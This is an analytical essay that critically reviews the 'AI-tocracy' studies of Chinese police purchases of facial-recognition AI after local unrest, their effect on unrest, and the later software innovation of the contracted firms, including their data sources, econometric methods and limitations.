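# Does China's surveillance state spur AI innovation? The "AI-tocracy" studies and their limits

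## What is the "AI-tocracy" claim, and what data can test it?

"AI-tocracy" is a term from economics for a stable situation in which artificial intelligence (AI) entrenches an autocratic government and that government's purchases sustain AI innovation. It comes from Martin Beraja of MIT, Andrew Kao and David Y. Yang of Harvard, and Noam Yuchtman, who was at the London School of Economics when the work appeared. Their evidence is limited to facial-recognition AI in China. This software detects faces in images or video and matches them to identities or to each other.

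The argument rests on two papers. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) reports that local unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial-recognition AI, that the purchases dampen later unrest, and that the firms with the contracts then produce more software, including software for private customers. Its companion paper, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), reports that firms release more commercial software after contracts that give access to more police data.

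### Why autocracy should be bad for innovation

Most political economists would have predicted something else. *Data, AI, and the State*, a set of lecture slides by Beraja (2022), describes the "conventional wisdom" as a fundamental mismatch between autocracy and innovation. The reasoning behind this view has two parts.

An autocrat depends on political power and the income it brings, and technological change and economic growth can erode both. New industries enrich people who owe the ruler nothing. Research going back to the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset in 1959 also links economic growth to changes in political institutions. A ruler who expects these effects has a reason to hold back new technology.

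The other part concerns the innovator. An autocrat whom no court restrains can take the proceeds of a company that someone spent ten years building, and people who expect that will build less. Beraja and colleagues accept that this threat is real in China, even for its most successful entrepreneurs, and point to the troubles of Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, after he angered the Communist Party. They also cite research on how corruption can draw talented people away from productive jobs.

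*How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (Dizikes, 2023), an MIT news article, mentions a significant body of research that supports the older view. In this research, democratic institutions produce more growth over time, partly because they create better conditions for innovation. Beraja says in the article that the China study does not contradict this research, but adds one way an autocracy can grow faster than it otherwise would.

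### The two conditions

The clearest statement of that route is in an earlier version of the paper, from August 2021. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2021), in *AI-tocracy*, set two conditions for what they then called "symbiosis":

1. Innovation must raise the autocrat's probability of staying in power.
2. The autocrat's spending on that innovation, for the sake of staying in power, must generate further innovation beyond the autocrat's own uses.

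Both conditions must hold. Better tear gas might help a ruler survive, but it probably fails the second condition because few customers outside the police want it. Better weather-forecasting software might be useful to every farmer and shipping company in the country but do little to keep the ruler in office. When both conditions hold, the technology strengthens the ruler, who buys more of it, and those purchases improve the technology, which strengthens the ruler again. Beraja and colleagues add that this loop has to be strong enough to outweigh what usually holds back innovation under autocracy, such as the fear of expropriation, and that this outcome is not inevitable.

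The economists' main historical example is the Soviet space programme. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, brought the regime prestige at home and abroad, and Soviet science supplied the missiles that protected it. In return, the state funded what became the world's largest community of scientists and engineers. Their other main example is imperial Germany, with its state-funded research institutes. The economists chose both examples because they fit the argument, which makes them weak tests of it. They concede that democracies can have the same kind of loop, and cite DARPA, the US military research agency whose work led to the internet. But they argue that the boost matters more to an autocracy, where the other conditions for innovation are poor.

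AI could fit this pattern. On the first condition, AI makes predictions that a ruler who fears unrest can use. Software can identify and track individuals, estimate who is likely to join a protest, and help officials target rewards and punishments, although *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, a 2026 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that false predictions limit this kind of repression. On the second condition, a government contract can cover a firm's fixed costs, as it might in any industry. An AI firm can also reuse the data from its government work, or an algorithm trained on them, in products for other customers, a benefit more specific to AI.

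That leaves three links to check in China: whether unrest leads the police to buy the technology, whether the purchases reduce unrest, and whether they lead to more innovation, including innovation unrelated to policing.

### How police buy facial recognition, and what a firm may see

Local governments do much of the buying. When a police department in a prefecture, the administrative level below the province, signs a contract with a company, the government's procurement database records what it bought, the date, the value and the winning bid. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), an independent analysis of about 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020, also describes purchases by both central and local governments, with coordination between the resulting systems that "remains partial at best". These local differences let the economists compare places, which they could not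 do if Beijing had bought one system for the whole country at once.

Both papers use the example of a contract of 29 August 2018 between an AI firm and a municipal police department in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang. Its purpose was to "increase the capacity of its identity information collection system". *AI-tocracy* says the system had to cover at least 30 million individuals, while the companion paper says it had to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. No city in Heilongjiang has close to 30 million residents, so images seems the likelier reading, unless the system also covered people from elsewhere.

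Besides money, the firm gets data it can use to develop commercial products. The companion paper gives the example of a company that runs facial recognition for a city's police. The company gains access to video from street cameras and, potentially, to pictures with names attached. It can use these to train a "tracking" algorithm, which matches a face in one video feed to the same face in another, or a "detection" algorithm, which matches a face in the video to a database of known people. It can then adapt the algorithm for a chain of shops that wants to follow customers around the store and predict what they will buy. Private substitutes for such footage are hard to find. Beraja and colleagues cite the founder of a leading Chinese AI firm, who said in 2019 that government data were the biggest source of data for firms of that kind.

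The economists infer a firm's access to government data from the nature of the job, and they measure the likely extent of that access by the number of surveillance cameras the local authorities had bought. They do not observe the data being transferred. Even if the police or the law keep the raw footage inside the department, the economists argue, the firm may still be able to reuse the algorithm it trained there, which they treat as equivalent for their purposes. They also note that video without names would still be useful for many applications.

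### The records behind both papers

Both papers use largely the same data. The economists began with 2,997,105 procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 from the Chinese Government Procurement Database, which the Ministry of Finance maintains. They also compiled a list of 7,837 firms in China that make facial-recognition AI, mostly from Tianyancha, a database of Chinese companies, and checked it by hand against the firms' descriptions and product lists. The list includes specialists such as Yitu, hardware makers such as Hikvision, and AI units inside conglomerates such as Baidu.

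They then matched the two. Out of 410,510 contracts with public security agencies, 28,023 involved a firm on the list. These are the "public security contracts" of the studies, and the buyers include:

- local police departments
- flagship surveillance projects such as Skynet
- border control and national security units
- offices for "stability maintenance", along with various "smart city" and urban management units

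Contracts are matched to firms by the seller's name, so an order placed with a company like Hikvision can count even if face-matching software was a small part of it. Of the listed firms, 1,095 (14%) had at least one contract, and those firms averaged about 26 each. Another 6,557 contracts between listed firms and other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and public banks, serve as a comparison group.

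The economists measured innovation by counting software registrations. Chinese firms have to register new releases and major upgrades with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the economists collected every registration by the firms on their list. They checked their records against the stock-market prospectus of Megvii, a large facial-recognition company, and found that they had all 103 releases listed there. They then used a text classifier, which is far from error-free, to sort the products by intended customer. A "visual recognition system for smart retail" is commercial software, a traffic-monitoring system for a smart city is government software, and products with no clear customer go into a general category. The count gives minor and brilliant products equal weight, so "innovation" in these papers mostly means new products and only rarely a scientific advance.

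The unrest data come from GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, which uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. It yielded 9,267 local events in China for 2014 to 2020, but a controlled press may leave some events out. "Unrest" here includes not only protests but also demands (such as for material aid or a policy change) and threats (such as to boycott something). Protests are the smallest of the three groups, at about a quarter of the total in the paper's summary table, and threats are the largest.

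Some of the published totals are hard to reconcile. The same summary table gives an average of 2.4 unrest events per prefecture per quarter over 8,167 combinations of prefecture and quarter, or almost 20,000 events, about twice the 9,267 in the text. The same calculation gives about 13,800 public security contracts, half of the reported 28,023, and about 18,700 contracts with other public bodies, nearly three times the reported 6,557. Beraja's 2022 slides give a different figure for police AI contracts, 10,677. The main analysis leaves out central and provincial buyers, which might explain a lower count of police contracts but cannot explain the higher counts of unrest events and other contracts. The article's main text does not discuss the difference. These discrepancies do not show that the results are wrong, but they mean that the headline counts indicate the scale of the data, not exactly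 what went into each calculation.

*Replication Data for: 'AI-tocracy'* (Yuchtman, Beraja and colleagues, 2023) contains the data and programs for the first paper, and *Replication package for: "Data-intensive Innovation and the State"* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) contains those for the second. Both are publicly archived, so outsiders can at least examine them.

### The statistical tools

Nobody ran an experiment. Police forces chose when to buy and firms chose when to bid, so the economists need to separate the effect of one factor from everything else happening at the time. They use four methods and one unit of measurement. The numbers in the next four examples are invented.

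Fixed effects are controls that remove lasting differences between places or firms, along with shocks that hit all of them in the same period. Suppose that a big city buys ten AI contracts in a normal quarter and a small one buys two. The big city also has more protests, but that may only be because it is big. So the comparison is between each city and its own average. If the big city buys 13 contracts after an unusually restless quarter, that is three above its norm, and if cities everywhere bought one more than usual in that quarter, two are left for unrest to explain. In symbols, the basic model is

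y<sub>it</sub> = βx<sub>it</sub> + γ<sub>i</sub> + α<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

where y is the outcome (contracts) in place i and period t, x is the suspected cause (unrest), γ is the place's own constant level, α is the shock common to all places in that period, and ε is whatever remains. The number of interest is β. The method cannot remove something that changed in one city at just the wrong moment, such as the arrival of a police chief who likes gadgets and provokes protests.

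An instrumental variable is meant to deal with that problem. It is an outside source of variation that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. *AI-tocracy* uses weather; the companion paper has no instrumental variable. For example, a thunderstorm may keep people at home in one of two towns with the same grievance. If stormy quarters have four fewer protests than calm ones, and the police buy one fewer contract in the following quarter, the estimate is 0.25 contracts per protest. A police chief's taste for gadgets does not bias this estimate, because it is unrelated to the weather. The method is valid only if weather affects police purchases solely through unrest, which is open to doubt.

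For the firms, the economists use an event study, which compares how outcomes change after an event with how they change over the same period for units the event had not affected. Here the event is a firm's first contract. Suppose a firm goes from five new products a quarter to eight after its first contract, while firms without a contract go from five to six over the same months. The estimated effect of the contract is then two products a quarter. The economists can also plot the gap quarter by quarter to check whether the firm was already pulling ahead before it won the contract. If it was, the contract is a poor explanation for its success. They look only at first contracts because later ones may be a reward for doing well on the first.

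Triple differences add a comparison between two kinds of contract. A police contract brings a firm money and connections as well as data, and an event study can't separate their effects. Suppose that firms gain three products, relative to firms without contracts, when their first contract is with police who have many cameras, and two products when it is with police who have few. The difference of one product might be due to the extra data, since both groups got a police contract and much of what goes with it. *AI-tocracy* compares police contracts with contracts from other public bodies, all from places with recent unrest. In both papers, the firms that win one kind of contract might have grown faster anyway, which would bias the comparison.

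*AI-tocracy* gives many of its results in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average, which allows protests and contracts to be compared on one scale. According to the paper's summary table, one standard deviation of unrest is 18.5 events per prefecture per quarter, against an average of 2.4, and one standard deviation of public security contracts is 3.5, against an average of 1.7. A spread that wide in unrest means that many prefectures have little or none in a given quarter and a few have a great deal. One standard deviation more unrest is therefore a large increase, which would take a prefecture with average unrest from two or three events in a quarter to about 21.

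## Do police buy facial recognition after unrest, and does it reduce unrest?

Fairly good evidence suggests that Chinese police buy more facial-recognition AI after local unrest. The evidence that these purchases then reduce unrest is weaker.

### What police buy after unrest

Beraja and colleagues compare the unrest in a prefecture in one quarter with the contracts its public security agencies sign in the next, since the police need time to draw up and award a contract. They estimate

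AI<sub>i,t+1</sub> = βUnrest<sub>it</sub> + γ<sub>i</sub> + α<sub>t</sub> + δ<sub>t</sub>X<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

This model adds one term to the fixed-effects model. X is a characteristic of the prefecture, such as economic output, population or government revenue, and δ lets its influence change from quarter to quarter. If rich cities started buying more AI in 2017, this term would account for the increase.

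The estimate of β is about 0.20 whichever of these characteristics the economists include. This means that an increase in unrest of one standard deviation, or 18.5 events, precedes an increase in procurement of 0.20 standard deviations. That is about 0.7 extra contracts, or one for every 27 extra events. (The paper's text describes the outcome as contracts per person, but its table describes it as the number of contracts; this conversion follows the table.) Beraja told IEEE Spectrum, in *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* (2023), that the economists see "a strong relationship with unrest". The relationship is strong in that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but for a prefecture with the average two or three events in a quarter, it amounts to about a tenth of a contract.

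The timing is also consistent with police buying in response to unrest. Procurement is only slightly above normal in the quarters before the unrest, rises sharply in the quarter after it, and then fades. If the city were in a long spending boom, purchases should have been well above normal beforehand too. In an earlier draft, the economists found no significant rise in AI purchases by schools, hospitals and banks after unrest, so a general local enthusiasm for AI is also an unlikely explanation.

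Police also buy more surveillance cameras after unrest, with one standard deviation more unrest preceding an increase of 0.42 to 0.44 standard deviations, or roughly 5,500 cameras, although the economists estimated the number from the price when a contract did not state it. In the year after a one-standard-deviation increase in AI contracts, police hire about six fewer recruits, and a larger share of those they do hire get desk jobs. Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that police use the software they buy, since it might replace patrols but still need people to review its output. But a department that has spent its budget on software might also just have less money for recruits. The drop in hiring is significant only at the 10% level, which means that if AI had no effect on hiring, chance would still produce an estimate at least this far from zero in up to one sample in ten.

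### Using the weather to isolate the effect of unrest

A local change such as a new police chief could still cause both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists use the weather as an instrumental variable. They proceed in five steps:

1. They collect 18 daily weather measures, such as rain, thunder, wind speed and visibility, from the station nearest to each prefecture.
2. They combine the measures with each other, because thunder may matter more on a day with poor visibility, for example.
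3. They combine the results with an indicator of whether unrest occurred anywhere else in China on the same day. When nobody in the country is protesting, the weather makes no difference. On a restless day, it might decide whether a crowd forms in a particular city.
4. They use a method called LASSO to select the combinations that best predict local unrest.
5. They add up the predictions for each quarter and test whether this predicted unrest, in place of the actual unrest, leads to more police purchases.

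LASSO stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". An ordinary regression chooses the coefficients b that make the prediction errors as small as possible. LASSO adds a penalty for the size of the coefficients, and minimises

Σ(y − xb)² + λΣ|b|

where y is the outcome, x stands for the predictors and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. With a heavy enough penalty, most coefficients become exactly zero, and the few predictors that remain are the selected ones. This matters because 18 weather measures give hundreds of combinations, and a researcher who could choose freely among them might find one that "works" by luck.

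With this method, the estimated effect of one standard deviation more unrest is 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, nearly twice the ordinary estimate of 0.20. But the result depends on how the data are split. The economists randomly divide the data into ten parts and select the predictors for each part using the other nine. The split depends on a "seed", the number that starts the random number generator, and the published estimate uses seed 1. They report in a footnote that 100 different seeds gave a median of 0.241, with the published estimate at the 87th percentile. The median is the better number to remember, and it is close to the ordinary estimate. A simpler set of predictors (rain, thunder and wind) and other estimation methods all gave significant effects between about 0.20 and 0.40.

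These estimates are valid only if the chosen combinations of weather and unrest elsewhere affect police purchases solely through local unrest. A flood could violate this condition by reducing the government's revenue and so its spending, although the estimate hardly changes when the economists control for revenue. A storm could also destroy cameras that the city then has to replace, or prompt the city to order a new monitoring system. The "public security" contracts include those of "smart city" and urban management units, which might well buy such equipment.

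The direction of the weather effect makes this more worrying. LASSO selects thunder combined with unrest elsewhere more often than any other predictor, in eight of the ten parts, and all the published weights are positive. Taken at face value, thunder on a restless day predicts more unrest, so storms do not work here by keeping people at home. Beraja and colleagues allow for this, since extreme weather can cause hardship and a poor official response can bring people onto the streets. But a storm that severe could also change what the local government buys for reasons other than unrest.

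Weather alone predicts local unrest only weakly, and when the economists used it alone to predict police purchases, LASSO selected no variables. They find this reassuring because it suggests that storms do not drive the purchases directly. However, the instrument also depends on information about unrest elsewhere, which is not random in the way that weather is. Suppose a wave of strikes spreads across southern China in the summer, when thunderstorms are common there. Police in a quiet southern city might buy AI because they are worried about neighbouring cities, and the economists would then wrongly attribute the purchases to unrest in that city.

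I would not put much weight on the instrument by itself.

But the ordinary estimate doesn't depend on these assumptions about storms, and it is similar in size, with timing that makes sense. The response is therefore most likely real, at around 0.2 standard deviations.

### Whether the purchases reduce unrest

Police buy AI where there is unrest, and unrest tends to continue from one quarter to the next (the correlation is 0.30). The prefectures with the most AI could therefore have the most unrest even if the AI worked well, so comparing them with prefectures that have little AI would not show whether it reduces unrest.

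Beraja and colleagues ask a different question. Some quarters have weather that, according to the LASSO predictions, usually brings unrest. If AI helps the police, such weather should bring less unrest in a prefecture with a large AI stock, meaning the facial-recognition AI its public security agencies had bought up to the previous quarter. Leaving out the controls, the model is

Unrest = β<sub>1</sub>Stock + β<sub>2</sub>Weather + β<sub>3</sub>(Weather × Stock)

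The estimates of β<sub>2</sub> and β<sub>3</sub> are 0.918 and −0.227. In a prefecture with an average AI stock, weather that is one standard deviation more conducive to unrest raises unrest by 0.918 standard deviations, or about 17 events. In a prefecture whose stock is one standard deviation above average, the same weather raises unrest by 0.918 − 0.227 = 0.691 standard deviations, or about 13 events, which is a quarter less.

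This estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a cut of about half. When the economists control for population, the estimate is a little larger (about −0.27) and significant at the 5% level. The estimated cut was a half in an earlier draft, which used a different selection of weather variables.

In a quarter with average weather, one standard deviation more AI goes with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, or about one event every seven quarters. The economists mainly find that when the weather favours unrest, it rises less where there is more AI. This reduction varies by type of event. For protests it is about a third, significant at the 10% level in the baseline version. For demands it is only 5% to 10% and never significant. For threats it is a third or slightly more, but significant at the 10% level only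 in the two of four versions that control for population.

Cameras alone show no such effect; the estimate is slightly in the wrong direction and not significant. When the economists multiply the AI stock by the camera stock, a one-standard-deviation increase in the product cuts the effect of the weather on unrest by about 60%. This could mean that cameras help the police only when they have software to search the footage. But in the same estimate, prefectures with more of both have more unrest when the weather is average, by 0.25 standard deviations. Perhaps places with more unrest buy more of both, which is the problem the method was supposed to avoid.

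### Other reasons the weather might matter less

Even if the weather is random, cities that buy a lot of AI may also be richer or have better-trained police, and either could make unrest less sensitive to the weather. The economists control for wealth's effect on the amount of unrest, but not for its effect on how strongly unrest responds to the weather. Cities' AI stocks also grew over the period, so the estimate partly compares later years with earlier ones. Anything else that made unrest less sensitive to the weather in the later years could look like an effect of AI.

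The economists run several placebo tests, checking for an effect where there should be none. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies should do little to stop protests, and its estimated effect is −0.044, which is not significant. This is some evidence against the idea that any modernising local government would show the same pattern. But it does not show that police and non-police AI have different effects, even though only the police estimate is significant. The estimates differ by about 0.18. If they were independent, the standard error of that difference (a measure of its uncertainty) would be about 0.12, so the difference would not be significant even at the 10% level. This calculation is rough because both estimates come from the same prefectures.

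Other tests are more reassuring. The effect of the weather does not change with past unrest or with the career incentives of local leaders, who might suppress unrest in other ways to win promotion. The AI result also holds when the economists let the effect of the weather vary with past police hiring. Running the same test for wealth and for the passage of time would be useful.

### What the unrest data miss

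All of these estimates use data from GDELT, which includes only events that news outlets report. Beraja and colleagues give several reasons not to worry about censorship. They cite research that Chinese censors generally do not target news of local unrest, and an argument that such news helps Beijing monitor local officials. They compared their counts with those from Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, and found "very similar levels". They also note that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, even though these differ in sensitivity.

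News outlets miss most protests even without censorship. Göbel and Steinhardt, in *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy* (2022), collected 3,107 protests in Guangzhou, Shanghai and Chongqing between January 2014 and May 2016. Two activists had gathered social media posts until their arrest in 2016, and these posts covered 93% of the protests. Domestic news covered 1.3%, and international news, including Radio Free Asia, covered 3.1%. GDELT and Radio Free Asia may therefore agree only because both miss the same protests. Göbel and Steinhardt did not test GDELT, but they chose large cities, where news coverage should be best.

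A larger dataset supports this. *CASM* (Zhang and Pan, 2019) used software to search Chinese social media and found more than 100,000 collective-action events between 2010 and 2017. Beraja and colleagues drew 9,267 events from GDELT for 2014 to 2020, and only about a quarter of those were protests. Zhang, Lu and Bai (2023) used the social media dataset to show that government accounts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, covered just 0.4% of protests. GDELT can also be difficult to use where the press is free. *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, by Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues, extracted protests from it for six European countries but had to collect additional data to make the analysis rigorous.

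Göbel and Steinhardt found that the odds of coverage in international news were about 14 times as high for protests with at least 500 people, and more than three times as high when the state used coercion. Random gaps in coverage would mostly add noise, and would probably make the estimated effect of unrest on police purchases too small, but these selective gaps could distort both halves of the argument. A police force that is cracking down may generate more news reports and buy more AI at the same time, even if unrest has not grown. And if AI helps the police keep protests small, or end them without visible force, some protests will still take place but go unreported. That would still be political control, but a weaker form than preventing the protest.

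Rain was associated with significantly fewer protests in their social media data but not in their news data, where the estimate was slightly positive. The news sample was small, so this is not strong evidence that the two sources differ, but it is a reason to be careful with the weather instrument, which relies on finding the effect of weather on protests in news reports.

### What surveillance cameras achieve

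Independent studies of Chinese surveillance mostly look at cameras and crime, and they find more benefit to the police than some researchers expected. Severine Arsene of the Chinese University of Hong Kong said in the South China Morning Post's *Surveillance state* that research suggested little correlation between more cameras and less crime, and that cameras sometimes just move crime elsewhere. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, have since found that crime fell faster between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, especially crime visible in public.

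Cities with more crime might install more cameras, so Ma and colleagues also needed an instrument. They used the presence of camera manufacturers in a city before the expansion, reasoning that a city with a local manufacturer will install more cameras whatever its crime rate. This works only if those manufacturers did not affect crime in some other way, such as by bringing jobs.

This result is compatible with the finding that cameras alone do not reduce unrest. A thief usually wants to avoid being seen, while protesters usually want attention, so a camera without face-matching software may deter the thief but not the protesters. The two studies also use different outcomes and different instruments.

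If cameras reduce unrest, part of the effect could come from residents who are happier with the government and have less to protest about, not only from people who are afraid to protest. In an earlier version of the crime study, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that denser surveillance was associated with a greater sense of security and more satisfaction with the government. *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities*, which combines procurement records from 2013 to 2017 with a national household survey, also links higher camera spending to a greater feeling of safety. Migrants, however, felt safer only if they had strong social ties, according to *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety*, the University of Oxford's summary of that research.

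## Do police contracts and police data make firms more innovative?

There is fairly good evidence that firms that win police contracts go on to release more software, including software for private customers. It is less clear how much of the increase comes from police data, because a contract also brings money, custom work and a prominent client.

### How a contract could help or hurt

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja and colleagues start with a model of a firm that makes software for both the government and private customers. Its commercial output is

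q<sub>c</sub> = F<sub>c</sub>(d<sub>g</sub>, d<sub>p</sub>, s, n<sub>c</sub>; X, C)

where d<sub>g</sub> is government data and d<sub>p</sub> is private data. The letter s stands for other things the firm can use for both kinds of software, such as a system for managing large datasets, and n<sub>c</sub> for things it can use for only one kind at a time, such as staff. X and C are characteristics of the firm and the contract. Output of government software depends on the same data and the same s, but on separate staff.

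An engineer who spends Monday on a police system can't spend it on a system for shops, whereas data and algorithms can serve both. The effect of extra government data on commercial output is therefore a sum of four terms:

Δq<sub>c</sub>/Δd<sub>g</sub> = ∂F<sub>c</sub>/∂d<sub>g</sub> + (∂F<sub>c</sub>/∂d<sub>p</sub>)(Δd<sub>p</sub>/Δd<sub>g</sub>) + (∂F<sub>c</sub>/∂s)(Δs/Δd<sub>g</sub>) + (∂F<sub>c</sub>/∂n<sub>c</sub>)(Δn<sub>c</sub>/Δd<sub>g</sub>)

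In order, these are:

- the direct benefit of using the data or the algorithm in commercial products
- a loss if the firm collects less private data because it now has government data
- a gain if handling more data leads the firm to build better tools
- a loss if the police job takes engineers away from commercial work

The total could be positive, zero or negative, so the model can't settle the question by itself.

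### Police with many cameras and police with few

The economists use surveillance cameras as a proxy for the data each firm received. From 5,837 contracts for cameras, they calculate how many cameras per person each prefecture had bought by the date of a firm's first police contract. They call the contract "data-rich" if the prefecture was above the median and "data-scarce" if it was below. They then estimate

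y<sub>it</sub> = Σ<sub>T</sub> β<sub>1T</sub>T<sub>it</sub>Data<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>T</sub> β<sub>2T</sub>T<sub>it</sub> + α<sub>t</sub> + γ<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

where y is the number of commercial products that firm i has released up to half-year t. T<sub>it</sub> marks how many half-years remain until the firm's first contract or have passed since, and Data<sub>i</sub> is 1 if that contract was data-rich and 0 otherwise. So β<sub>2T</sub> follows the firms with data-scarce contracts, and β<sub>1T</sub> is the extra output of the firms with data-rich ones.

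Three years after the contract, firms with data-scarce contracts have 5.8 more commercial products, and firms with data-rich contracts have 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 is the estimated effect of the extra data (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9), and equals about a fifth of the commercial software these firms had released before the contract. Government software also increases, by 5.6 products after a data-scarce contract and by a further 2.9 after a data-rich one, so the police work does not seem to crowd out commercial work.

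About three quarters of the commercial increase after a data-rich contract therefore also occurs after a data-scarce one. Some of that shared increase could still come from data, since police with few cameras also have footage. But the study supports attributing only the remaining 1.9 to data, and even that depends on the number of cameras being a good proxy for the amount of data.

The gap also grows unevenly. It is 1.0 products after one year, 0.5 after 18 months, 0.8 after two years and 1.9 after three. Before the contract, firms that later won data-rich contracts were not pulling ahead of the others, which makes it less likely that the gap continues an earlier trend.

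### Other explanations for the gap

On average, firms with data-rich contracts start out two or three years older than the others, with more capital ($35 million against $20 million) and more software already released (27 products against 21). Such firms may also grow faster, and fixed effects would not correct for that. Beraja and colleagues therefore let the time path of output vary with an index of the firm's age, capital, funding rounds and earlier software, and the result barely changes.

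A data-rich contract might also bring benefits other than data, and they test several of these:

- **Capital, tasks and market access:** They control for an index that combines the value of the contract, the tasks in its text and the economic output per person of the prefecture that issued it.
- **Reputation:** They look only at subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract through another subsidiary. A new contract should say less about the quality of such a firm.
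- **Political ties:** They leave out contracts with Beijing and Shanghai and, separately, firms' contracts in their home province.

The gap remains in each case. The tests for reputation and political ties are fairly convincing, but the index is weaker because it combines three quite different things into one number and may not control well for any of them.

They also compare police contracts with contracts from other public bodies, assuming that the police have more data, and find a similar pattern. They argue that this makes selection an unlikely explanation, because police contracts go to firms with more capital than other public contracts do, while data-rich police contracts go to firms with less capital than data-scarce ones. A footnote lists the capital of firms with data-rich contracts as $13 million and that of firms with data-scarce contracts as $61 million, but the paper's summary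 table lists $35 million and $20 million. If the table is right, the firms with access to more data have more capital in both comparisons, and this argument fails.

In *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, the economist Matilde Bombardini (2021) praised an earlier draft and could think of only one alternative explanation that it did not address: prefectures that use cameras intensively might pick firms with better growth potential. For example, an experienced police department might see a demonstration of a promising product that a firm has not yet released. The firm's past output would not reveal this promise, so neither the similar trends before the contract nor the controls would rule out this explanation. The published version does not fully answer this objection.

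Bombardini also noticed that commercial software increased at the same time as government software. If a firm first trained an algorithm on police footage and then adapted it for shops, the commercial products should come later. The published estimates show no such delay. After one year, the extra output is 1.0 commercial products and 0.8 government products. Adapting an algorithm may be quick, but both kinds of software would also increase together if the whole firm were growing.

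She also suggested checking prices, because firms should accept less money for a data-rich contract if the data are valuable. The published paper reports that these contracts attract more bidders and lower bids. This fits the data explanation, although a police department with many cameras might also attract firms because it is likely to buy more later.

### Whether firms can keep what they learn from police data

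Cameras per person may be a poor measure of how much data a firm gets. Bombardini illustrated this with two cities in Heilongjiang, using invented camera numbers. Suppose Harbin, with 10.6 million people, has 100,000 cameras and Daqing, with 2.9 million, has 50,000. Daqing would count as richer in data, even though Harbin has twice as many cameras and more faces to record. Beraja and colleagues reply that a dense network records the same face many times, which is useful for training. They also get similar results using the total number of cameras.

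A bigger problem is that the firm might not be allowed to keep any of the data. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, examined a facial-recognition contract between Yitu and the railway police in Nanjing. The contract required Yitu to return all data and delete its own copies. Yitu also had to hand over the source code, documents and development tools it had made for the project, without keeping a copy. Terms like these would stop the firm from keeping the footage and would prevent much of the reuse of algorithms that the economists' argument relies on.

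Cheng and Lim think funding and the work of customising products for the police explain the increase in innovation better than data do. They describe the increase as one in patents, although the two studies count software. Their explanation fits the 5.8 products that follow even a data-scarce contract better than it fits the additional 1.9 that follow a data-rich one, because the economists control, though only roughly, for contract value and tasks.

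Cheng and Lim offer little evidence on contracts. They discuss only two in detail, and one of those is for cloud services from Huawei. The police signed tens of thousands of contracts with facial-recognition firms, and many could have looser terms than the ones they discuss. Firms may also ignore the terms, and Cheng and Lim do not rule out informal data sharing.

A firm that fully complies with such a contract still keeps its engineers, who have learned how to match faces on a crowded street at night. Beraja and colleagues try to separate the effect of this learning from the effect of the data. They find that firms with data-rich contracts also release more software for storing and managing data, which suggests that they learn from the work. The commercial gain barely changes when the economists control for how much of this software a firm had made before the contract, so they conclude that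 the data or algorithms have an important direct effect. But a firm's earlier products only roughly predict what it will learn from a new job. The 1.9 products may well come from working with a lot of police data rather than from keeping it.

### Contracts that follow unrest

The second half of *AI-tocracy* tests whether a contract that the police probably signed for political reasons leads to more innovation. This test does not depend on how much data the firm received. Beraja and colleagues infer the motive from the timing, calling a police contract "politically motivated" if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter.

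Two years after their first such contract, firms have about 10.7 more products than they would otherwise have had, an increase of 48.6%. Of these, 5.1 are commercial, 3.5 are for the government and the rest have no clear customer. The 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, roughly 3.5 to 18. Firms showed no clear difference in output before the contract.

Police contracts from prefectures with unrest might go to unusual firms or bring political connections, so the economists also compare them with non-police contracts from prefectures with as much unrest. The table gives the number of extra commercial products after two years. The economists control for firm size and contract value, which they combine into one index.

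| Comparison group | Reported unrest | Unrest predicted from weather |
|---|---|---|
| Firms without a contract | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Firms without a contract, with controls | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Firms with a non-police contract | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Firms with a non-police contract, with controls | 2.0 (not significant) | 1.6 |

The controls make little difference in the comparison with firms that have no contract. In the comparison with non-police contracts, they reduce the estimated gain from 5.5 to 2.0, with a confidence interval from about −1.2 to 5.1. That interval is compatible with no effect and with nearly all of the original gain.

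Beraja and colleagues reply that controlling for the value of the contract is arguably "overcontrolling". A large contract lets a firm hire people and build products, so removing the effect of its value removes part of what they want to measure. This is a good reply if the question is whether political spending produces innovation, but not if the question is whether police contracts offer something that a hospital contract of the same size does not. It also doesn't address the other half of the index, the firm's size before the contract. That size is not an effect of the contract, and the published results do not separate it from the contract's value.

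The weather-based estimate of 1.6 is still significant with the controls. For this estimate, the economists use unrest predicted from the weather to decide which contracts count as politically motivated. This helps if booming places have both more unrest and more innovation, but police departments could still be giving contracts to the more promising firms, whatever the weather.

The economists find that firms produce at least as much commercial software after police contracts that follow unrest as after those that follow calm quarters. The political motive therefore doesn't seem to hurt commercial innovation, though contracts that follow unrest might come with special demands that distract a firm from its commercial work.

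### Exports

Beraja and colleagues treat exports as a sign that a firm has reached the technological frontier. They used press releases, news reports and the bibliography of a report on AI surveillance from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, to find 176 export deals by the firms on their list. Firms with a politically motivated police contract were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with a non-police contract from a place with similar levels of unrest.

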